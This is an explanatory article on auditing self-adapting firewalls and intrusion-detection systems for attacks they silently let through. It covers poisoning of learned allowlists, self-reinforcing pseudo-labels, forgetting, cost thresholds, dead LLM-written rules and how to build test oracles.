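# Auditing self-adapting firewalls and intrusion detection for attacks they wrongly let through

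## Learning firewalls and why their misses go unnoticed

A firewall is a device or program that controls which traffic may pass between computer networks, or between a network and a single machine. Traditionally, an administrator writes its rules. Some firewalls are now self-adapting, meaning that software changes their rules, statistical models, thresholds or exceptions based on what it learns from traffic or feedback. In some products, the software revises the rules or model from traffic every few minutes.

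A self-adapting firewall can start to let through attacks that it should block, usually without raising an alarm. A security team can look for these failures by sending the firewall test attacks and counting how many get through. To show why such testing is useful, this section explains what these systems decide and why one of their two kinds of mistake is much harder to notice than the other.

### What a firewall decides

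A firewall compares arriving traffic with a policy, then passes it, blocks it, or passes it in altered form. The simplest kind checks only a packet's source, destination, protocol and port. These checks never caught every attack, and *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes threats moving gradually from those lower layers of network traffic to the applications above them. A web application firewall (WAF) is meant to stop attacks on web applications. It sits in front of a web server, inspects requests to the application, and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

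An intrusion-detection system (IDS) watches traffic and raises alerts. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* uses the term "intrusion prevention system" for products that can also try to stop the attack. Administrators can usually turn that ability off, so the same product may be either. The guide dates from 2007 and is still current. NIST retired a draft revision because the comments on it no longer fit the technology.

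All of these systems sort traffic into harmful and harmless, and all make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless activity that the system takes for an attack. A false negative, or miss, is an attack that it fails to identify. According to NIST, nobody can eliminate both, and in most cases reducing one increases the other.

There are two broad ways to write the policy. One is to list bad traffic using signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known threats, and have the system look for them in whatever arrives. Signatures work very well on known threats but poorly on new or altered ones. In NIST's example, a signature for an email attachment called "freepics.exe" does not match "freepics2.exe".

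The other way is to use an allowlist, which lists good traffic and blocks the rest. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend that firewalls in general block whatever the policy does not expressly permit. For a web shop, an allowlist might name the pages that exist, the form fields on each page and the sort of value each field may hold. It can block an attack that no one has seen before, but it can also block a new feature of the shop. Anomaly detection is a related statistical method, in which the software builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and flags large departures from it. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job does not run during the training period, it will probably set off an alert when it next runs.

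A signature list lets an attack through when it has no entry for that attack, whereas an allowlist does so when one of its entries is too broad. Overly broad allowlist entries deserve attention once software is writing them.

### The adaptation loop

A fixed description of normal traffic becomes outdated as applications change. NIST distinguishes a static profile, which stays the same until someone orders a new one, from a dynamic profile, which the software adjusts constantly. Self-adapting firewalls use dynamic profiles. *Changing How a Security Policy is Built*, a manual from F5, a large maker of network equipment, describes the adjustment cycle in the company's web application firewall (WAF) for versions up to 21.0.

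1. Observe the traffic. The software collects requests to the application and, if the administrator chooses, the application's responses as well.
2. Label or score it. Nobody marks each request as honest or hostile, so the software has to infer which is which. An older manual from F5 gives the basis for the inference: behaviour counts as legitimate use when it recurs across enough different user sessions and IP addresses over a period of time. For addresses that the administrator has listed as trusted, a single session is enough by default.
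3. Update the policy. The software adds the web addresses, form fields and cookies that have passed the previous step. It also generalises. Once it has met enough similarly named fields (ten, by default) it can replace them with one wildcard entry, so that "param*" stands for every name beginning with "param", including names that nobody has sent yet.
4. Deploy the result. The new policy takes effect, and the loop starts again on the traffic that follows.

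A policy version is the full set of rules, model weights, thresholds and exceptions that determines what the firewall blocks at a given moment. Each pass through the loop can produce a new version, so an audit result describes the version in force during the test and may be out of date the next day.

Most of the risk comes from the labelling step, which treats frequent activity as legitimate. Malicious activity can be included in a learned profile by accident, which NIST calls a common problem. This is one of several ways a firewall learns to let attacks through.

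### How much the software does, and who approves it

Vendors use "AI" for quite different arrangements, so it is useful for an auditor to ask what the software in each one changes by itself and what a person still has to approve.

In the most limited arrangement, a model only scores traffic. Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, sells a product of this kind. According to its documentation page *Bot scores*, scores run from 1, where Cloudflare is quite certain that a request was automated, to 99, where it is quite certain that a human sent it. Customers write their own WAF rules to block, challenge or allow requests by score. They approve these rules but have no say over the model that produces the scores, which keeps changing after a rule is approved. Cloudflare (2025) explained after an outage that it generates a new file of the model's input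 features every five minutes and publishes it across its whole network.

Other products write the policy from traffic. F5's WAF can do this with different levels of supervision. In automatic mode, the software enforces most of its own suggestions and leaves a few for a person to review. In manual mode, a person must accept each change before it takes effect. With learning disabled, the software makes no suggestions. *Build Transformative Security with AI-Powered WAF Detections* (Walter, 2026) describes a newer example from Akamai, which also delivers and protects websites. Its models analyse live traffic, generate candidate detections and check them against real traffic on Akamai's platform. Akamai's researchers then review the candidates that pass before any are deployed. The customer chooses only whether a detection raises an alert or denies the request.

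The most ambitious products use agents, programs built on language models that carry out a task over many steps. FireMon, which sells software for managing firewall policies, announced a set of them in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *FireMon Agentic AI helps teams investigate access and prepare policy changes*, one agent takes a request for network access, works out which devices and policies it affects, and prepares the rule changes. The agent pauses when a person must choose between valid alternatives. It saves nothing until the person accepts the proposal, and accepted changes are not pushed to the firewalls automatically.

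SiliconANGLE's *Terra Security's Prevention writes the firewall rules to block proven exploits* (2026) describes agents from Terra Security, a start-up that probes its customers' systems for weaknesses. The agents confirm that an attack works and check whether the customer's existing defences stop it. If the defences fail, the agents generate a firewall rule and validate it against the same attack. The customer's security team deploys the rule, and a human must approve sensitive production changes. Validating the rule is a real improvement on deploying it untested, but the test covers only one attack and doesn't show what else the rule does.

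All of this comes from manuals, announcements and press coverage of those announcements. These sources are decent evidence of what companies sell and where they have put the approval step, but they don't show how well the products work or how often an approver catches a bad change.

### Why nobody notices a miss

A silent policy failure occurs when the policy in force admits traffic that it should block and nothing in normal operation reports the mistake. If a firewall lets an attack through but an IDS behind it raises the alarm, the firewall has still failed, but the failure is not silent.

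People tend to notice when a firewall wrongly blocks traffic. A customer cannot pay, tries again, gives up and complains, or a monitoring system registers that traffic has stopped. Companies have built many tools to respond to these signs. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents*, from July 2026, describes one at Amazon's cloud business. When an alarm fires, a chain of services passes it to an AI agent, which reads the firewall's logs and rules, finds the change that caused the blockage and proposes a fix for review. Amazon's three worked examples all involve lost connectivity. The alarms draw on the firewall's metrics or the application's health, and an application that has just answered an attacker's request will often look healthy.

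Nobody complains when the firewall lets an attack through. The attacker will not report it, and the log records it as an unlabelled allowed request like any other. Searching the log afterwards is difficult because any automatic check good enough to find the attack could in principle have been built into the firewall to block it. Running next month's signatures over this month's logs helps a little, since they include knowledge that was not available at the time. Sometimes fraud or stolen data reveals the attack, but by then the policy has been failing for a while.

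An IDS can also reveal traffic that a firewall wrongly let through. NIST suggests giving the IDS a copy of the firewall's ruleset so that it raises an alert on traffic the firewall should have stopped. This works for configuration errors because someone wrote down the intended rules separately. But if the rules are copied from a firewall that has learned the wrong ones, the IDS won't raise an alert on the attacks they allow.

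The imbalance affects how people tune these systems as well as what they notice. Each complaint is a reason to loosen the policy, and no comparable stream of reports gives them reasons to tighten it. The sales material also emphasizes false positives. Walter reports that Akamai's testing showed "zero false-positive impact" but gives no figure for attacks missed.

NIST observed, however, that many organisations prefer to accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. That observation covers systems that mostly alert, where a false positive takes an analyst some time. On a WAF that blocks requests, the same error loses a sale, and fewer businesses would probably accept the trade.

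### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 included a small, well-documented case of a detector that stopped detecting without producing an error. Cloudflare traced the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, with no attacker involved. After the change, the query that built the bot model's feature file began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than the software's limit of 200.

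Cloudflare was then moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version crashed and returned error pages. Errors on customer traffic began at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. The old version returned no errors and kept handling requests, but it gave every request a bot score of zero.

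Cloudflare's documentation explains that a bot score of zero means the bot system did not evaluate the request, not that the request is safe or human. Because low scores indicate bots, a rule that blocked every score below some threshold would have blocked these unevaluated requests from both people and bots. Cloudflare says that customers with bot-blocking rules would have seen large numbers of false positives.

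If a customer had blocked only requests with a score of exactly 1, the same fault would have admitted every bot, with no error page and no complaints. Cloudflare reports no such case, so this is an inference from how the scores work. Whether the fault blocked traffic or let bots through depended on how each customer had written the comparison.

The outage also affected Cloudflare's email filtering, where the effect was closer to a silent miss. The filter temporarily lost a source of IP reputation data. Mail kept arriving as usual, but spam detection became less accurate and some checks for newly registered domains did not trigger. Cloudflare observed no critical impact on customers, though undetected spam is hard to observe.

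This was an ordinary software fault, not a firewall learning the wrong lesson, and the harm Cloudflare describes from the bot scores was wrong blocking. Still, the case shows that a detector can lose all ability to tell one request from another while the system around it reports no errors. Sending in a few requests with known correct answers would have caught the failure, which monitoring for crashes would have missed.

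### A shop with a WAF that relearns every night

In this invented example, an online shop's WAF relearns its policy every night from the traffic it has handled, and the new version is in force by morning. An auditor tests the WAF with 800 scenarios, which are pieces of test traffic that each have a stated correct decision. Half are attacks and half are legitimate requests. The 400 attacks fall into ten families of 40, grouped by how they work. One family, for example, consists of attempts to slip database commands into a form field.

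The test's two main figures are the miss rate and the false block rate. The miss rate is the share of attack scenarios that the policy admits, counting only those that the auditor delivered to the WAF and that would do harm if they reached the shop. The false block rate is the share of legitimate requests that the policy blocks. A WAF that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but a false block rate of 100%, and one that admits everything has the reverse. A WAF whose model gave every request the same score, as Cloudflare's old proxy did, would either block everything or admit everything if its rules looked only at the score.

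Real failures are likely to be less clear-cut. Suppose all 400 attack scenarios count, and one night's learning makes the policy allow one family of attacks but changes nothing else. The WAF still blocks 360 of the 400 attacks, or 90%. All 400 legitimate requests go through as they did the day before, the shop takes its usual number of orders, and no customer has reason to call.

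## How a firewall learns to let attacks through

After one night of learning, the invented shop's WAF let through a family of attacks it had blocked the day before. An attacker might have planted examples in the training traffic, or the software might have trained on its own wrong verdicts. Retraining on recent attacks might have made the model worse at detecting older ones. The software might have begun to block too little because it gives complaints too much weight, or it might have replaced a working rule with one that never matches anything. An auditor needs to know which of these happened because the repairs differ. Cleaning the training data won't fix a rule that searches the wrong part of a request.

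### Poisoned learning

Poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data a system learns from, so that it learns to accept them. A firewall that learns from live traffic is vulnerable because anyone who can send the application a request can add to the training data. The request usually has to get past the current policy first, since these systems tend to learn from traffic they allowed.

*WAPP* (2026), a study from the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's branch in Egypt, measured how much poisoned traffic it takes to make a firewall let attacks through. The WAPP system watches traffic and writes an allowlist rule for each page or function of a web application, limiting what each form field may contain. The researchers ran these rules in Coraza, a web application firewall (WAF), alongside the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of attack signatures. They used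 this setup to protect three test applications: Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA), OWASP Juice Shop and a purpose-built program called Airport. None of the traffic came from real users.

This kind of learner records which characters appear in a field. If every username contains only letters and digits, the rule permits nothing else, which blocks most attacks because they need punctuation. But if an attacker plants a few "usernames" containing that punctuation, an unguarded learner adds it to the permitted characters, and the rule then allows attacks that use it.

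The study used these measures:

- The payload evasion rate is the miss rate under another name.
- The whitelist contamination rate is the share of learned rules that accept at least one attack.
- The poisoning failure score is the harmonic mean of those two rates. The researchers call a policy "Resilient" up to 0.10, "Degraded" up to 0.40 and "Broken" above that.
- The false block rate stands apart from the score, with a limit of 5%.

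For example, if a field has one rule and it admits half the attacks, the evasion rate is 0.5 and the contamination rate is 1. The failure score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, so the policy counts as Broken.

For the main experiment, the researchers switched off WAPP's defences and trained it on 990 legitimate records plus varying amounts of poison, entered as successful requests that the WAF had not flagged. Then they sent ten attacks to DVWA's username field. With no poison, the policy blocked all ten. At 0.2% poison (about two records), it admitted between one and two attacks on average over three runs, which made it Degraded. At 0.5% (about five records), it admitted five on average and was Broken. From 1% upwards, it admitted all ten.

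In a smaller pilot, poisoning let attacks through without blocking any legitimate traffic, so nobody would notice. The researchers trained on 800 clean records and tested with 200 legitimate values and ten attacks. Eight poisoned records raised the miss rate from zero to 90%, and the false block rate stayed at zero at every level of poisoning up to 20%. This is expected, because widening an allowlist can only reduce the traffic it blocks.

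A policy can also fail without poisoned training data. In Airport's free-text comment field, the policy admitted three of the ten attacks after training on clean data, and its failure score of 0.46 counts as Broken. Ordinary comments contain much of the punctuation that attacks use, so a rule loose enough for the comments also fits some attacks. An auditor who finds a gap in a free-text field should therefore not assume that an attacker created it.

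#### What trust filtering achieved

WAPP's defence is seven checks on the training traffic. The software discards requests that the WAF flagged, ignores sources that the WAF flagged repeatedly, and learns only from requests that the application answered successfully. It requires at least 50 observations from at least 50 addresses, spread over at least 12 hours. An optional cap limits how much one address can contribute. The last check, a frequency floor, allows a special character in a field's rule only if it appears in at least 90% of the observed values.

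The researchers tested these checks on a separate dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records. Resilience, which they define as one minus the failure score and not as the share of attacks blocked, rose from 53% with no filtering to 90% with all seven checks. A profiling method that Kruegel and Vigna published in 2003 reached 62% on the same data. With all seven checks, the miss rate fell from 35% to 9%, and the share of contaminated rules fell from 73% to 11%.

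Most of the improvement came from stricter rules, since 40 of the 116 poisoned records survived the filter. The frequency floor was the only check whose removal, on its own, lowered resilience, which fell to 77%. The floor also held against a simulated attacker who used 60 addresses and continued past the 12-hour minimum. The character this attacker tried to introduce never appeared in more than half the values.

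The checks also blocked legitimate requests. On the filtering dataset, the full set blocked only about 2% of them, but that dataset contained no free text with a lot of punctuation. When the researchers repeated the earlier poisoning experiment with WAPP's default defences on, the policy admitted no attacks at any level of poison up to 10%, but it blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment. A shop could not run such a policy for long, and loosening it would leave the shop open to attacks again.

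WAPP also gives each rule a confidence score between 0 and 1, based mainly on how many addresses, observations and active hours support it. A rule for the DVWA username field had a high score of 0.77 but blocked 28 of 43 legitimate usernames in a realistic sample. In the main calibration, every rule, including one that scored zero, blocked all 13 genuine attacks. The researchers concluded that the score mainly reflects how much evidence a rule has, not how safe it is. These tests concerned wrong blocking, but the score probably has the same weakness when the traffic is poisoned, since planted requests also add addresses, observations and active hours. A high score is therefore a poor reason to leave a rule out of an audit.

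The 0.2% and 0.5% thresholds come from one field and ten attacks, with the learner's defences turned off. Commercial products already have some defences, and several of WAPP's minimum counts come from their manuals. The figures show that a handful of records can be enough to make a learner let attacks through, but an auditor can't use them to work out how many it would take for a particular product.

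The problem is old. *WAPP* cites 2008 work in which Cretu and colleagues had anomaly detectors clean their own training data without a trusted clean sample, and 2018 work in which Jagielski and colleagues altered learned models by injecting training examples. Poisoning can also be gradual, with harmful examples changing the policy slightly at each update. Each version then looks much like the one before, so an auditor will see the change only by comparing the current version with a much older one.

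In an allowlist, poisoning shows up as a rule that widened because of very few requests. An auditor can find the update that added a character or wildcard and read the requests behind it, if the firewall keeps both its training records and its policy versions. Many missed attacks in one field, while false blocks stay flat or fall, also suggest poisoning. Neither sign proves intent, because an unusual but legitimate request can also widen a rule.

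### Learning from its own verdicts

A self-adapting firewall can learn to let attacks through even if no attacker tampers with its data. Labeling traffic correctly takes a lot of work because a person has to examine it, so some systems use their own predictions, called pseudo-labels, for the next round of training. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, states the assumption behind this method, that high-confidence predictions are likely to be right. That assumption becomes less reliable as traffic diverges from the original training data. If the system then mistakes an attack for harmless traffic, it can use that mistake as a label to train the next version.

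Suppose the shop's WAF works this way and receives 100 requests that use a new variant of a known attack. It classifies 70 of them as harmless with high confidence and adds them to its examples of harmless traffic. The next version is trained on these 70 mislabeled attacks, so it may well pass 85 of the next 100, and each of those strengthens the error further.

The best-documented case is *DroidEvolver* (2019), a detector for malicious Android apps that updates itself during use, without true labels or human involvement. It combines the scores of several simple models and retrains them on labels it generates itself, called pseudo-labels. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined it in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (2021), after removing sources of bias from the original evaluation. They found flaws in how the system produced and used its pseudo-labels,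 and its performance degraded rapidly as the model poisoned itself. Their repaired version, DroidEvolver++, changes how the models' scores are combined and how the pseudo-labels are used in training.

Later work treats this as a general hazard. *MORPH* (2024), which also adapts malware detectors with pseudo-labels, notes that even highly confident predictions can be wrong and leave malware undetected. *LFreeDA* (2025) avoids repeated self-training because errors can spread fast when the data has changed severely. Kan and colleagues were more hopeful about pseudo-labels, which they saw as a promising answer to the shortage of human labels as long as designers take great care to let only good ones into an update.

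All of these papers study software files, not network traffic, so they don't show how quickly a firewall would decay. However, *ADAPT* mentions Insomnia, a network intrusion detector that adapts with a related technique. A weaker form of the same loop may be common. If a firewall learns only from requests it allowed, its current verdicts determine what it trains on next, even if it never explicitly labels anything.

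The system's own statistics will look good because it checks its predictions against labels that came from those predictions. An auditor should find out what share of the labels came from outside the system, such as from analysts or confirmed incidents. If almost none did, the accuracy figure on the product's dashboard is little help in judging how many attacks the system misses. A stronger sign of this fault is the system being highly confident that requests are harmless when an independent reviewer calls them attacks.

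### New attacks and forgotten ones

A model can also fail because it stays the same while traffic changes. Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder, who work on Android malware, distinguish new families of malware, new variants within existing families, and shifts in the whole population of apps. The fairly close equivalents in web traffic are an attack on a newly discovered weakness, a rewritten version of an old attack, and a redesign of the shop that changes what legitimate requests look like. Any of these can leave gaps in a policy that used to be adequate.

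Retraining a neural network on recent data alone can overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The model may then stop detecting last year's attacks, which attackers are free to use again. Signature lists don't have this problem unless someone deletes a signature.

Knapińska and Furdek studied the problem in 2026 in optical networks, the fibre links that carry most long-distance data. Their detectors use measurements of the light signal to detect whether someone is interfering with the fibre. In their example, an attacker disturbs the polarisation of the light, switches to jamming, then returns to the first method. A detector that never updates still recognises the first method but cannot adapt to the jamming. One that updates continuously adapts to the jamming but may then fail to recognise the first method when it returns.

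Their remedy is to replay old attacks during training. The detector updates in batches of, say, 100 measurements. If its accuracy on a batch drops below a set level, such as 90%, the software replaces harmless measurements with stored attack measurements until attacks make up half the batch. A batch with four attack measurements would receive 46 more from storage. In tests on a dataset with six types of physical interference, the detector recovered faster when an attack came back. The size of the gain is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, replay cut average adaptation time by 37%, but according to its introduction, an additional 37% reduction came from combining replay with a deeper neural network.

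Replay also depends on knowing that accuracy has dropped. Knapińska and Furdek assume that the operator can later label intrusions the detector missed. In a silent policy failure, nobody knows about those intrusions, so measured accuracy stays high and replay never starts. Stored attacks are still useful, but someone has to use them on a schedule instead of waiting for measured accuracy to fall.

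More training on recent attacks isn't a full solution either. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* found that existing retraining methods fell short when only a few examples of the changed malware were available. According to that paper, the model needs to learn features that old and new samples share and ignore those that helped only with the old ones. A new attack often first reaches a firewall as just a few requests, so firewall operators could face the same problem.

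An auditor can distinguish the two faults fairly well by testing the attack against stored versions of the policy. If the attack is new and no stored version blocks it, the model has probably gone stale. If an earlier version blocked the attack but the current one admits it, forgetting is a possible cause, especially if the attack had been absent from recent traffic. Poisoning can also produce this second pattern, so the auditor needs the training records too. Determining whether updates do harm on average requires comparing many versions.

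### When false blocks cost too much

In the cases so far, the firewall has misjudged the traffic. It can also let attacks through when it assesses the traffic correctly, because someone has set a high penalty for blocking legitimate traffic.

Suppose the WAF estimates for each request the probability *p* that it is an attack, and that these estimates are accurate. Let a missed attack cost *M* and a false block cost *F*. Admitting the request has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking is cheaper when

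*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the penalty is 20 for a missed attack and 1 for a false block, the firewall should block any request with an attack probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the shop responds to complaints by raising the penalty for a false block to 5, the threshold becomes 5/25, or 20%. The firewall then lets through every request between 4.8% and 20% that it used to block, although the model's estimates have not changed.

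If 1,000 requests each have a 10% chance of being an attack, about 100 are attacks and 900 are honest. With a penalty of 1 for blocking an honest request and 20 for admitting an attack, blocking them all gives a total penalty of 900 and admitting them all gives 2,000, so the firewall blocks them. If the penalty for blocking an honest request rises to 5, the total for blocking becomes 4,500, and the firewall admits all 1,000 requests, including the 100 attacks. This may be the right decision if the new penalty reflects the actual cost of losing a customer. It is a failure if the penalty rose only because customers complain about the firewall's mistakes and attackers don't.

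Underreporting missed attacks can raise the blocking threshold even if no one changes the cost assigned to each error. Suppose the software learns from recorded costs, and its records include every false block but only one missed attack in ten. If a miss costs 20 and a false block costs 1, the recorded cost averages 2 per miss. The software therefore learns a threshold of 1/3 and admits requests that have a 30% chance of being attacks.

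#### Rewards in two experimental firewalls

The weight a firewall gives to each outcome is easiest to see in firewalls that use reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. *Adaptive Firewall Strategy Generation and Optimization Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and Yang, 2025) describes FireRL, whose actions are to add, change or remove firewall rules. Its reward has four parts, which the operator can weight differently: credit for blocking threats, a penalty for dropping legitimate packets, a penalty for adding delay, and credit for complying with the organisation's security policy.

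The formula has no separate penalty for admitting an attack, although elsewhere the paper describes a possible negative reward for failing to stop one. But a firewall that admits an attack misses the reward for blocking it, which has the same effect as a penalty of that size. Leaving aside delay and policy compliance, the threshold again depends on the ratio of the weight for threats blocked to the weight for packets wrongly dropped, so an auditor needs both weights.

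The credit also requires someone to know which packets were threats. FireRL trained on simulated traffic, where the labels are available. On a live network, the firewall gets no credit for blocking an attack that nobody recognises and no penalty for admitting it. FireRL's throughput measure multiplies the flow of packets by one minus the false block rate and adjusts for delay, so admitting every attack would not lower it either.

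*AI-Driven Dynamic Firewall Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning for Anomaly Detection and Prevention* (Ahmad, 2025) describes the reward for a second system, ADF-RL, in words, without a formula. The reward rises when the firewall blocks malicious traffic and falls when it raises a false positive or misses an attack. It ranges from −10 to +10, but the paper doesn't give the penalty for each kind of error. A separate neural network scores how anomalous the traffic is, and that score helps shape the reward. If this network fails to recognise an attack, the learner may get little or no signal that letting it through was a mistake, which is again the problem of a system learning from its own verdicts.

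ADF-RL sets its anomaly threshold at 0.7. If the anomaly score were an accurate attack probability and the firewall blocked only above the threshold, this setting would imply that a false block is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed attack (0.7/0.3). Anomaly scores are often not probabilities, so this is only a way of reading the number. But it shows how a default setting can contain a judgement that nobody has discussed about which error is worse.

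Zhao, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Firewall Policy Optimization Based on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, schedule rules using a reward that combines delay, throughput and the false positive rate. Their abstract mentions no term for missed attacks, which could be harmless if the software only reorders rules without changing any decision. Alam and Sultana, in *An adaptive firewall framework using deep reinforcement learning*, explicitly penalise successful attacks and give rare, severe ones extra weight in training. They tested their system on fixed records, where the firewall's actions could not affect later traffic, and they leave live enforcement to future work.

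None of these papers documents a working firewall that became too lenient because of complaints. The arithmetic shows this would happen under the stated costs, and the reward designs show where those costs enter. How often it happens in practice is unknown.

After a change of this kind, missed attacks cluster just below the blocking threshold. The model gave them fairly high attack scores, but the firewall still admitted them. The false block rate falls as the miss rate rises. In WAPP's pilot, by contrast, the false block rate was zero before and after poisoning. The auditor should ask for the history of thresholds, weights and exceptions, and the reason for each change.

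### Rules that never fire

A firewall may identify an attack, then write and install a rule against it, and still admit the attack because the rule doesn't work. Yamamoto and Katsurai (2026), in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules*, tested how often this happens with software-written rules for Suricata, a widely used IDS that compares traffic with signatures.

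The study covered attacks on 281 known vulnerabilities in routers, cameras and similar connected devices, each exploitable with a single web request. It compared six ways of producing a rule for each attack. RuleXploit, GRIDAI and a method labelled Moreno have a language model write the rule directly. CMIRGen and AutoCombo extract signatures statistically. In the sixth method, which the study introduced, a language model picks out the part of the request that carries the attack and describes what makes its value malicious. Software checks that description against ordinary traffic and a mock server, and sends failures back for revision up to 13 times. A conventional program then writes the rule, so the language model doesn't have to produce correct Suricata syntax.

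| Method | Who or what writes the rule | Attacks detected | Harmless traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and Katsurai's method | Conventional program, after checks | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| RuleXploit | Language model | 72.7% | 5.3% |
| GRIDAI | Language model | 69.5% | 0.5% |
| CMIRGen | Statistical extraction | 54.9% | 10.3% |
| AutoCombo | Statistical extraction | 40.9% | 4.3% |
| Moreno | Language model | 14.7% | 0.0% |

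The researchers tested each rule on the same attack it was written to catch. The detection rates therefore measure whether the rules work at all, not whether they would catch a variant. Even on this easy test, the three methods that use a language model to write rules missed 27% to 85% of attacks.

According to the failure analysis, those three methods produced a rule for most attacks, but many of the rules never fired. Some searched for the wrong text, and others searched the wrong buffer, which is Suricata's term for a part of the traffic such as the web address or the request body. A rule that searches the address for something that arrives in the body will never match, even if it describes the attack accurately. The two statistical methods mostly failed before producing a rule, because they found no distinctive feature to base one on.

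The paper's own method also failed on 18.5% of attacks, producing no rule for them. A missing rule is easier to manage because the gap is visible, whereas a dead rule looks like protection in any inventory. The hard cases included attacks that bypass a login or extract information, because the request itself often looks normal.

A check for false positives will not find dead rules. Moreno flagged no harmless traffic but detected only 14.7% of attacks. When the researchers removed the checking and revision cycle from their own method, detection fell from 81.5% to 41.3%, but the false positive rate stayed at 0.0%. An approver who tries a new rule on a day's ordinary traffic and sees no complaints still doesn't know whether the rule can catch an attack. Terra Security's practice of testing a new rule against the attack that prompted it would reveal this fault.

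All the language-model methods in the comparison used Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on local hardware. Larger models might make fewer mistakes with buffers and match strings, so the failure rates may not apply to current commercial products. Each rule still needs to be fired once, because an error may not be visible in its text alone.

Settings can also keep sound rules from blocking attacks. The OWASP Core Rule Set adds up points for suspicious features and blocks a request when the total reaches a threshold. In one test, *WAPP* sent five standard attacks through the rule set. The WAF admitted all five with the threshold at 100 and blocked all five at the recommended threshold of 5. In a wider test on Juice Shop, WAPP's own learned rules admitted 12 of 100 attacks. All 12 targeted pages whose addresses end in a numeric ID, and changed the address enough that the page's learned rule no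 longer applied.

An auditor can begin with the hit counter, which records how often each rule has matched. A rule that has matched nothing for several months is worth investigating, but it may not be faulty, because the attack may not have arrived. To find out, the auditor can use a safe test environment to send the attack that the rule is meant to catch. If the counter stays at zero, the rule isn't running or doesn't cover that request. If the counter rises and the request still gets through, the rule works and the fault is in a threshold, an exception or the action attached to the rule.

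## Stating what the firewall must block

An auditor who sends the shop's WAF a test request must know beforehand whether the WAF should block it. Software testers call the source of that answer a test oracle. *Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems* (2019) describes the oracle problem, which arises when it is extremely difficult or impractical to work out the correct result for a test. Security testing often has this problem.

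Auditors can't use the WAF's own logs, scores or rules to decide what it must block, because the test would then only show whether the WAF is consistent with its own earlier output. Labels from analysts have the same problem if the analysts mostly click "accept" on the product's suggestions.

### Four places to get the answer

The best starting point is a written requirement that describes the harm, such as "no request that alters the database query may pass". This covers attacks nobody has seen yet, because it describes what a request does, not how it is worded. To apply it, the auditor can run a test copy of the shop, log the query each request produces, and compare its structure with the query that page normally sends. A customer's search term is allowed to change a value in the query but not to add a command.

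*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), a study of AI agents that simulate and write network software, shows how to turn requirements into tests. Its 51 test cases come from requirements stated in the network protocols. A separate small program checks each security property and reports that the attack succeeded, that it was blocked, or that the result is inconclusive. The researchers also checked each attack case by switching off only the protection it was meant to test. If the attack still fails with that protection off, something else is stopping it, and the case doesn't test that protection.

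A written requirement is wrong wherever its author forgot something or worded it loosely. The sentence about database queries doesn't cover a request that fetches a private file. It would also wrongly prohibit an advanced search page that adds conditions to the query when the customer ticks a box.

Auditors can also decide what the firewall must block by observing which requests harm a deliberately vulnerable target. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) submitted 240 payloads (the parts of requests that might carry an attack) to practice applications such as DVWA and WebGoat. Forty were benign. Of the other 200, the researchers classed 151 as effective and 23 as having a verified mechanism. Nine failed, and the researchers could not settle the remaining 17 in that environment.

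This method catches an attack however innocent it looks, but the result applies only to the target tested. An attack on database software that the shop doesn't use may succeed at the practice site and do nothing at the shop, while an attack on the shop's own code may work only at the shop. The auditor should record payloads like those 17 as unknown, because an inconclusive test is not evidence that a request is safe.

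The auditor can also compare the WAF's decisions with those of an earlier policy version or a signature firewall. This takes little effort and quickly reveals a sudden loss like the shop's missing family. It finds nothing if both systems have the same gap, and it raises false alarms when the newer policy has improved. When Sun and colleagues tested ModSecurity, an open-source WAF, with the OWASP Core Rule Set, it blocked 113 of 117 exploitable attacks and 15 of 75 benign requests. An auditor who took its decisions as the truth would have been wrong about 19 of those 192 cases, or about 10%. The auditor can therefore use disagreements between two firewalls to choose which requests to examine, but needs another way to decide which firewall is right.

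The fourth source is a consistency rule, for example that two requests with the same effect should get the same decision. Testers call checking such a rule metamorphic testing. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct decision, because if the WAF blocks one request and admits the other, at least one decision is wrong. This works well for rewritten versions of known attacks, but it fails when the WAF admits both versions. On the night the shop's WAF stopped blocking a whole family of attacks, every pair within that family would have passed the check. Someone also has to establish that the two requests have the same effect.

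Even with these methods, a person must judge the results of some tests. *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (2022) sorts standard security tests by how far software can judge the result. The tests it classes as manual include those that check whether a user can bypass the intended steps of a process.

A language model may be unreliable for that work. *SOCpilot* (2026) uses a fixed rule engine to check the actions that language models propose during security incidents, because a second model could give different verdicts on different runs, which would make the verdicts hard to audit. The four language models that Sun and colleagues tested caught 95% to 98% of the exploitable attacks but flagged 28% to 40% of the benign requests. Eight attacks were each missed by at least one model. When the researchers asked all four models to explain those eight, every model identified and explained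 four of them well, so a good explanation is weak evidence that a model's verdict is right.

### What software can check completely

The auditor can check some parts of a policy without test requests. A rule based only on addresses, protocol and port has an exact meaning, so software can compare it with a requirement for every possible packet. IPv4 allows over a million billion billion combinations of source address, destination address and destination port, which is too many to test individually. But each rule treats whole ranges alike, so software can check the ranges instead.

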